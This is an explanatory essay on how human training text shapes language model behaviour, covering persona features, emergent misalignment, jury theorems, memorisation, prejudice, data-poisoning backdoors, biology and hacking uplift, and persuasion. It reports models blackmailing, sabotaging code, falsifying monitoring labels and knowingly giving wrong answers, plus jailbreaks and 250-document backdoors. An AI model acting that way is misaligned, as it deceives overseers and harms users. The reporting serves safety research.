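Post-training mainly changes which persona a model uses by default. After post-training, GPT-4o normally answers as a polite assistant and refuses many requests that a base model would simply continue. But it still has the personas it learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the base model and used it to find the toxic persona feature in the post-trained model too. Strengthening that feature made the model adopt the persona. A jailbreak prompt that asks for an assistant with no morals activates the same feature.

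Features connected with the assistant can have the opposite effect. Vetter and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice, and strengthened a feature that responds to a model's statements about being an assistant. The misalignment rate fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. The bad training had evidently left the helpful character in place, as good training does with the villain.

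Differences in pretraining data can also outlast post-training. Tice and colleagues gave their four models identical post-training, with more than 2 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model pretrained with text about badly behaved AI ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. However, hostile documents had a lasting effect on some versions that received them only towards the end of pretraining.

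The post-training in this experiment dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, not with cases where an AI system might itself deceive people or seize power. That may be why the best-behaved model became slightly worse after post-training. Claude's blackmail had a similar explanation, since safety training based on conversations didn't fully carry over to a model acting on its own.

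Kutasov and colleagues found that adding examples of the right behaviour was not always enough to close such a gap. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 test-like scenarios in which the AI always resisted temptation, its average rate of blackmail, sabotage and similar acts fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger, and it also improved behaviour in a broader set of tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

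Emergent misalignment looks easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Good health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, but the model retrained on it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

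A repaired model can also pass general tests and still misbehave in some settings. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models given further training on harmless data no longer showed emergent misalignment on standard questions, but still showed it on prompts resembling the original bad examples. A company that had accidentally trained a model on insecure code might therefore ask it about world domination, get a reassuring answer, and miss the problem until a customer asked for code.

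Some developers' strongest models still have comparable problems. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. It's unclear from these cases whether the models were drawing on personas from pretraining, responding to bad incentives in post-training, or both. To separate these causes, a developer would need to apply the same post-training to models with different pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues did, but with models large enough to do more than choose between two answers.

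## Does exceeding human knowledge remove the faults of human text?

Exceeding human knowledge removes some faults of human text but not others. A model can know more than any of the people it learned from, partly because their scattered mistakes cancel out. This doesn't remove mistakes that most people share, and a model may repeat those more consistently than people do. A well-informed model can also still lie to a user or help a fraudster, because knowing more doesn't determine how it uses its knowledge.

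### Playing better chess than the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the text of moves in chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players below a certain rating and never received the rules or the players' ratings. In games against the chess program Stockfish, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than that of any player they had learned from.

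They did this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest output. At temperature 1, a model chooses moves with the probabilities it has learned. At another temperature T, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 40% of players in a position would find the good move, 35% would make one blunder and 25% another. A model that has learned these probabilities plays the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 79% of the time at 0.1. Near zero, it almost always plays the good move, because that is the players' most common choice.

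At temperature 1, a perfect imitator's score is the average of its sources' scores, so it can't be higher than the best source's score. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting in which all the sources face the same positions. Lowering the temperature acts like a vote among the sources, which can score higher than the best of them because weak players often choose reasonable moves but blunder in different ways. It raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

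The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The stronger players' moves were indeed less varied. If none of the players understands an endgame principle, a vote among them presumably won't reveal it. The researchers say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

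### Why a majority can be right 98% or 2% of the time

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority does better than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. The question has two possible answers, every voter has the same probability p of being right, and one voter's being right makes no difference to the chance that another is. With an odd number of voters N, the probability that the majority is right is

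Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than N/2

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

| Number of sources | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
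|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column describes a popular misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. If each source has a 60% chance of repeating the myth, a person who asks one of them at random gets the truth 40% of the time. A model that follows the majority of 101 such sources gets it 2% of the time, because following the majority removes errors scattered among the sources but reinforces errors that most of them share.

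Real models depart from Condorcet's assumptions in ways that both help and hurt. Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer can win without a majority as long as no single wrong answer is more common. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with a network of facts about made-up people and places. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text the experts generated. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Sources that are right 40% of the time therefore mislead a model only if many of them make the same mistake, as they do with a myth, a slogan or a common prejudice.

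People also aren't equally reliable on every question. Suppose each person is right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 40% of the time on the rest because the evidence is misleading. The majority answer among 101 people would be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, or right about 80% of the time overall. If each person had the same average accuracy, 60%, on every question, the majority would be right 98% of the time. Adding a million more people wouldn't help, because most of them would also be wrong on the misleading questions.

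Independence is the least realistic assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Web authors also copy from each other, and some pages appear in a dataset dozens of times. If ρ is the average correlation between sources' errors, then N sources carry about as much information as

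N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This follows from a formula for the variance of a vote in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). With a correlation of 0.21, 101 sources are worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than 4.8. A majority of five independent sources, each right 60% of the time, is right only 68% of the time. That is a rough guide to what correlation does to the 98%, because the exact result depends on how the errors cluster.

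Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the 0.21 correlation among ten language models judging other systems' work. They concluded that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Web pages on a given subject could be more or less correlated than that.

### Mistakes that models share

If averaging removes scattered errors first, better models should increasingly share the errors they have left. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if both were accurate overall or if they came from the same developer. Similar training methods could also explain part of this pattern, so the result doesn't prove that the remaining errors come from human text.

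Shared errors can make a group of models less reliable than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

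Voting works better when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one model produce 12 answers to each problem and used agreement with other models to choose among them. On AIME-24, a set of competition mathematics problems, this did as well as a perfect selector would have with the same answers. The method still can't remove errors that the models share. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier forecasting experiment in which the median prediction of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

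The shared mistakes may also spread back to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that if many people consult the same three to five models, their judgements become less independent. Future models trained on those people's writing would then have fewer independent sources to average.

### Imitated falsehoods in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of shared human error. Its 817 questions cover subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories, and were written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a false belief. The researchers were looking for what they called imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training data. *DISCO* (2025) gives an example from advertising. Models often answer "Gillette" when asked which company makes the objectively best razor a man can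 get.

The best model in 2021, the largest version of GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access on a sample of 250. In most families of models, the larger versions did worse, and the largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models are better at predicting web text, including the superstitions it contains.

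The design of the test partly explains this. Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which biased the remaining set against that model. But *Scaling Language Models* (2021) notes that larger models in other families also did worse. When Lin's team changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the difficulty came from the misconceptions rather than the style of the questions.

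The scoring also favoured models that said little, because it counted "No comment" and true but useless remarks as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Instructions that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful raised its overall score but not the share of its answers that were both, so they seem to have made it more cautious without bringing out much hidden knowledge. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question. That version was flawed too, as TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, because simple rules could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions.

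By January 2025, the relationship between capability and score had reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often scored highest, and gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. The newer models had much more post-training than GPT-3, which had mainly learned to predict text. Their training data may also have included the questions, which had been public for more than three years. It's hard to say how much each factor raised the scores.

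The reversal is still good evidence that a model doesn't have to repeat every popular myth in its data. But Lin and colleagues supplied a source for each correct answer, often a page like a Wikipedia article, so the truth was already written down. A model with a perfect score could still repeat human errors that nobody has noticed yet.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model can avoid a popular mistake if it learns that some sources are more accurate than others. It learns this by predicting text, as it learns personas, because a medical journal and a forum for miracle cures answer the same question differently. Abreu and colleagues call the resulting improvement "skill selection". They divided their network of invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert a different set of strengths. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts overall, a model trained on enough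 experts answered almost every question correctly.

The experts had to write mostly about what they knew. Abreu and colleagues set the probability that an expert would write down a given fact as

α × s + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy in that area and α, between 0 and 1, is how closely the expert sticks to familiar subjects. With α at 1, an expert who is right 5% of the time in some area writes down 5% of the facts there. With α at 0.8, the figure is 24%, nearly five times as much unreliable text. The model's accuracy fell as α did.

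On the web, lawyers probably do write more about law than other people. But someone convinced that vaccines cause autism may post about it far more often than a doctor who knows they don't. The experiment also seems to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately, so it didn't directly test a myth that thousands of people repeat in the same words.

Learning which sources are reliable doesn't make a model write like them. A base model can continue either a journal article or a forum post, and post-training has to make it write like the reliable sources by default. The ability to recognise a bad source could also help a model imitate one.

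A model can also combine facts that never appeared together in one source. If one writer knows where an inventor was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a model trained on both might name the river in the inventor's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues tested a larger model, from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, on questions that required combining facts from different experts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing common answers. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Combining facts helps with science, but it also lets a model assemble harmful instructions from pages that were harmless separately.

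### What rewards replace and what they inherit

Voting, choosing sources and joining facts all depend on what people have written. Reinforcement learning can go beyond that when a program can check the answers. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe it as far stronger than earlier champion programs, whereas the chess models they trained by imitation stopped at a rating of about 1500.

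Rewards give training a goal other than imitation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of systems that learn by copying, notes that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes combining imitation with rewards, so that a system starts from imperfect demonstrations and then surpasses them. Developers train large language models in roughly this order, first to imitate human text in pretraining and then with rewards.

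Pretraining still determines what a model is likely to try. Suppose a model gives a popular wrong answer 99% of the time and the right answer 1% of the time. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of giving the right answer at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the checker can then reward that answer. If the model gives the right answer only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%, so there is usually no right answer to reward. Rewards can therefore correct a mistake that people share, but only if the pretrained model gives the right answer often enough for it to appear during training and something can check it.

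The system that checks a model's answers may contain the same human mistakes. If the people rating answers believe a myth, they will reward the model for repeating it. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested a classifier trained on human annotations on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. It scored 0.311 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so it tended to favour the false answers. These were short and confident, while the true answers were longer and more hedged. The result shows how human judgements can pass on a preference for confident mistakes. It doesn't show that commercial reward systems have the same weakness, because this classifier wasn't built to train chatbots.

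Each reward also measures only part of a model's behavior. A program that checks proofs will reject an invalid step, but it doesn't test whether the model would write a scam letter. Training on mathematics therefore does little directly to remove what a model learned about fraud, or the personas it learned in pretraining. A badly chosen reward can make matters worse, as it did with o3-mini. Such a fault comes from both the reward and human text, so removing the text might not prevent it.

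### Knowledge and aims

A con artist who studies psychology can get better at deceiving people. Bostrom (2012) generalizes this point in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent can use this skill to cure diseases or count grains of sand on a beach, and getting better at planning doesn't by itself change which of these it wants.

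Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. Neither claim shows that a model trained on human text will have bad aims.

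One objection is that Bostrom's argument succeeds only because of how he defines intelligence. If real intelligence includes understanding what is worth doing, then an agent devoted to counting sand lacks part of it. Bostrom replies that an agent could lack this understanding and still be extremely good at planning. That seems enough for his purpose, because a system's planning ability largely determines how much damage it can do.

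The thesis fits current language models less well. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that some of Bostrom's replies rely on an agent with stable, overriding final goals. A language model's behaviour can change with its instructions or persona, so it may not have a single such goal. The practical question is which behaviour its training makes likely, and whether greater knowledge improves it.

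Greater knowledge could help a model recognise bad sources, since it may know that a racist pamphlet misstates the evidence or that a miracle cure doesn't work. This argument is strong where the harm comes from a mistake, as when a model recommends a useless treatment in error. It is much weaker for fraud, where the writer usually knows the truth and hides it. Anthropic found a milder case of a model knowingly giving false answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the prompt suggested that the user would misuse the correct answers. The motive may have been good, but the same ability to withhold the truth could also serve harmful ends.

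A more ambitious reply is that better knowledge improves moral judgement. Many prejudices rest on false claims about the people they target, so a model that rejects those claims has less reason to accept the prejudices. Pretraining data also contain much moral argument, and a model that understands it could notice when a popular attitude is cruel or inconsistent. Some philosophers even hold that anyone who fully grasped the moral facts would want to act on them. Bostrom answers that a system might plan very well without grasping those facts.

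Anthropic's training experiments give the reply some support, since examples of good behaviour worked much better when they included ethical reasons. But Claude had very probably read similar reasons in pretraining, and it still misbehaved until further training connected them to its own behaviour. Moral knowledge seems useful for improving a model, but not sufficient by itself.

Human text could pass on motives as well as knowledge. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind made from a human brain might keep some human motivations even after engineers had made it far more intelligent. The comparison is imperfect, because a language model is not a copy of a brain and learns from millions of people who want different things. But if a model did inherit human motives, compassion could survive an increase in ability as easily as spite.

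An agent with settled bad aims might use its greater ability to protect them. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He makes an exception for an agent that wants to become better, for example by becoming more compassionate. Greater intelligence would help an agent improve itself in this way, but the agent would first have to want to improve.

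## Do the harms grow as models become more capable?

Some harms grow with capability and others don't. Larger models have copied more of their training text word for word, and the strongest models of 2026 can help with attacks that weaker ones can't. But recent models haven't become steadily more likely to comply with harmful requests as they've improved. The answer also depends on whether "growing" means that harmful answers make up a larger share of all answers, increase in total number, or become more serious.

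### Rate, volume and severity

The harm that a model does through its answers can be written as a product:

total harm = number of answers × share that are harmful × average severity

Total harm can grow even when each answer is less likely to be harmful. Suppose a model gives 1 million answers a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, for a total of 100 harmful answers. Its successor gives a harmful answer only 1 time in 50,000, but use grows to 10 million answers a day, so it gives 200. The developer can truthfully announce a fivefold drop in the rate of harmful answers, although their number has doubled. If the average harmful answer is also three times as damaging, total harm is six times what it was.

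One answer that helps somebody break into a hospital's computers could do more damage than a million insults, so a model's rarest failures may matter most. Greater capability mainly makes harmful answers more severe, because a weak model can't write a working attack even when it doesn't refuse. People also tend to use a better model more, which gives it more chances to cause harm. Post-training and safety filters mainly lower the share of answers that are harmful, which is usually easier for a developer to test than severity or amount of use.

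### Going along with harmful requests

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted, and released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters for subjects such as biology and hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares both with three earlier models on requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows how often each model helped with a harmful request and how often it wrongly refused a harmless request on a sensitive subject. It lists the models roughly in order of capability, and none had special instructions from an app.

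| Model | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.5% | 0.35% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.01% |

Across the five models, harmful help did not rise or fall steadily with capability. Sonnet 4.6, probably the weakest, gave harmful help least often and Mythos Preview most often, but the stronger Mythos 5 gave it less often than Mythos Preview. The models had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Anthropic also averaged the Sonnet and Opus results over tests with and without written reasoning, while the other models always use written reasoning.

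Wrongful refusals fell from 0.40% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.03% for Mythos 5. Part of the drop may come from Mythos 5 refusing less overall, since it also helped with harmful requests slightly more often. But Anthropic's reviewers noticed that it was better at judging a conversation as a whole. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, Mythos 5 refused the later requests because the earlier ones together pointed to such a campaign.

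The testers chose these requests because they were harmful, so the 2.9% figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5's ordinary answers are harmful. In Anthropic's own app, which adds instructions and filters, Fable 5 helped with about 1.5% of harmful requests, half its rate without them. Anthropic found that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected this by changing the app's instructions. A company that builds its own product on the model wouldn't automatically get that correction.

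A model probably learns much of the content of a racist rant from harmful text in its training data, but post-training and filters largely determine how often users see one. A more capable base model should, if anything, imitate a racist more convincingly, because it predicts all kinds of writing better. The HAVOC test can't show whether this is true, because its base models differed in training as well as capability.

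### Copying training text word for word

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured copying by giving models the opening of a passage from the models' training data. They counted the passage as memorised if the model, always choosing the likeliest token, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The GPT-Neo models they tested had 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same dataset, the Pile.

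Every tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model reproduced. To check whether the larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the copying was memorisation.

The 19 points apply to an unusual sample, because the researchers deliberately included many passages that appear hundreds of times in the Pile. They put the share of the whole dataset that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at a minimum of 1%. The trend also can't continue indefinitely. Starting from the 40%, it gives

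share memorised ≈ 40% + 19 points × log₁₀(parameters ÷ 1.3 billion)

This comes to about 53% at 6 billion parameters and passes 100% at around 2 trillion. The line must flatten somewhere, so we can't use it to estimate how much a leading model of 2026 would copy.

Longer prompts also led to more copying. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. The need for a long prompt gives private documents some protection from strangers, because anyone who has the first 450 tokens of a document already has a good part of it. But developers who test with short prompts will underestimate how much the model has memorised.

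*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same growth with size in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. But developers can reduce memorised output by up to a factor of ten by removing duplicates from the training data, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorised two to five times more than smaller ones in the same family, so good deduplication could more than cancel the growth across those sizes. Anthropic says it removed duplicates from the data for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which should help, but that doesn't show how much the models still copy.

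Copying depends more directly on the training text than most harms do, because a model can't reproduce a passage from memory unless it was trained on it. But the text doesn't have to be toxic for copying it to cause harm. For example, the open web contains passwords and voter records.

### Open and hidden prejudice

A model shows open prejudice if it insults a named group or treats its members worse when a prompt identifies them. Hidden prejudice can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention race. For example, a model might judge the writer of "he at home" less suitable for a job than the writer of "he's at home" because of the dialect alone. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) studies this hidden prejudice.

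Greater capability and more post-training needn't affect open and hidden prejudice equally. A person rating a model's answers can see an insult and mark it down. But if the model recommends one applicant for a cleaning job and another for an office job, each recommendation may look reasonable, and the prejudice appears only when someone compares many pairs of applicants who differ only in dialect. Post-training could therefore make a model more polite about a group without making its decisions fairer.

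Anthropic reports that its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, performed much like its earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. This is mild evidence against a rise in open prejudice. These prompts also cover political balance and elections, so the overall result is weak evidence of how a model responds to dialect.

Hateful text is an obvious source of prejudice, but ordinary text could also contribute to hidden prejudice. Filtered datasets contain so little African American Language that they may include few examples of nurses or accountants writing in the dialect. A model might learn from this that such people don't use it, and removing racist pages wouldn't correct that.

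### Hateful captions in larger image datasets

Harm can also grow with the dataset, even if the model stays the same. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared the captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B-en, a later English dataset about five times as large. The rates of hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, as measured by a classifier, were all higher in the larger dataset, so the number of hateful captions grew by a larger factor than the dataset did.

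The larger dataset may have contained more hateful text because of how LAION chose its images, rather than because of its size. LAION used CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture matches its caption, to discard poor matches. It kept pairs scoring at least 0.3 for the smaller dataset and lowered the threshold to 0.28 for the larger one. The researchers suggest that the lower threshold let in more hateful text, or that LAION had turned to lower-quality parts of the web to find enough images. A developer could avoid both problems, but would have to accept fewer images or search harder for good ones.

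In their newer audit, Mendu and colleagues flagged nearly twice as large a share of FineWeb as of C4. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, so the difference also suggests that filtering matters a lot. The share of hateful content doesn't have to rise as a dataset grows, but the total amount almost certainly will unless filters improve quickly.

### Poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in a training dataset to change what a model learns. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned text.

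In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

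For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Controlling 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length. An attacker therefore doesn't have to work harder as models grow, and the attack may become easier, because a larger dataset draws on more pages where someone could plant text. A successful attack can also affect more people if the larger model has more users.

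This does not prove that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Writing gibberish is a mild harm. The planted documents contained long stretches of random tokens, so a filter that discards pages with high perplexity would probably catch them, though it might miss poisoned text written in fluent prose. Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Most commercial models get a lot more training after pretraining, which might also weaken backdoors.

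A more dangerous version of the attack worked during fine-tuning. The team trained one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps through a contractor, and less research has examined how practical that would be.

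All of the harm from poisoning comes from the planted text, but gibberish promotes nothing harmful, so the audits wouldn't classify it as toxic. Even an accurate count of toxic pages wouldn't measure this risk.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The fear about knowledge is that a model could help an amateur do something that previously needed an expert. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in summer 2025, with their safety classifiers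 switched off.

Only 4 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of those with the internet alone (6.6%). The models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but the trial was a weak test of smaller effects because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

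Other results were a little more favourable to AI. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

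One explanation for the poor result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models, which fits that explanation. But bad advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a new analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It looks closely at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work.

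The original analysis counted 56 people with AI who requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues then found from laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If only those 29 had a chance, the success rate would be 41%. This probably overestimates the rate for novices in general, because people who choose correctly may also be better in the laboratory. Still, many participants had evidently failed before their practical skill mattered.

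Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they respond better to badly written questions. A repeat of the trial might well show more benefit from AI, although better advice doesn't guarantee that a novice will follow it correctly. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Harmful text seems to have contributed almost nothing to these results. The tasks were standard biology that textbooks, research papers and teaching videos explain for good reasons.

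### Expert attackers and Mythos 5

Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about skilled attackers. It said Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could make their work on chemical or biological weapons considerably easier. The company judged that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

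Its strongest evidence for such expertise came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts on plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert did better than all three teams with one. The graders estimated that comparable plans would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

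With only six teams, that ranking isn't very strong evidence. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without an expert would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had AI, so the exercise can't show directly how much the model helped. The estimate of working days is the graders' opinion. When five other teams used the model to plan catastrophic attacks, every plan had at least one critical gap. The model also invented data and was poor at producing new ideas. Anthropic couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

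Anthropic judges that its more capable models could give more help. In the same month, it described the possible help from Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, as limited, though with some uncertainty. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model still couldn't replace the rare experts. These are all Anthropic's assessments of its own products.

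Anthropic's conclusion and the laboratory trial are compatible. Hong and colleagues studied beginners doing physical work with models from 2025, while Anthropic mostly studied experts making plans with a model from 2026. Experts can notice made-up numbers that beginners often miss. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, the model also gave more help to people who already knew more.

Reviewers said Mythos 5 was good at recombining and extending published knowledge, which suggests most of its usefulness to an attacker comes from ordinary science. Later training probably also contributes by making the model better at long tasks. Text that advocates terrorism could supply motives or choices of target, but Anthropic's results don't suggest that it supplies much of the biology.

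The increase in capability is easier to measure in software. Anthropic gave its models security flaws in the Firefox browser and counted how often they produced a full working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. The models probably learned this skill more from ordinary code, security writing and training with rewards than from criminal forums, although the test doesn't separate these sources.

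Safeguards can reduce the risk to users even as models become more capable. In another test, an automated attacker tried to trick models into completing harmful hacking tasks with their usual safeguards switched on. It got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the tasks and Fable 5 only 5%, even though Fable 5's underlying model is more capable. Still, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute took only a few hours to find a way to get answers to single hacking questions. The safeguards also wouldn't stop somebody who stole the model, and Anthropic thinks a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of stealing it.

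### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with skilled human persuaders. In their first experiment, members of the British public rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

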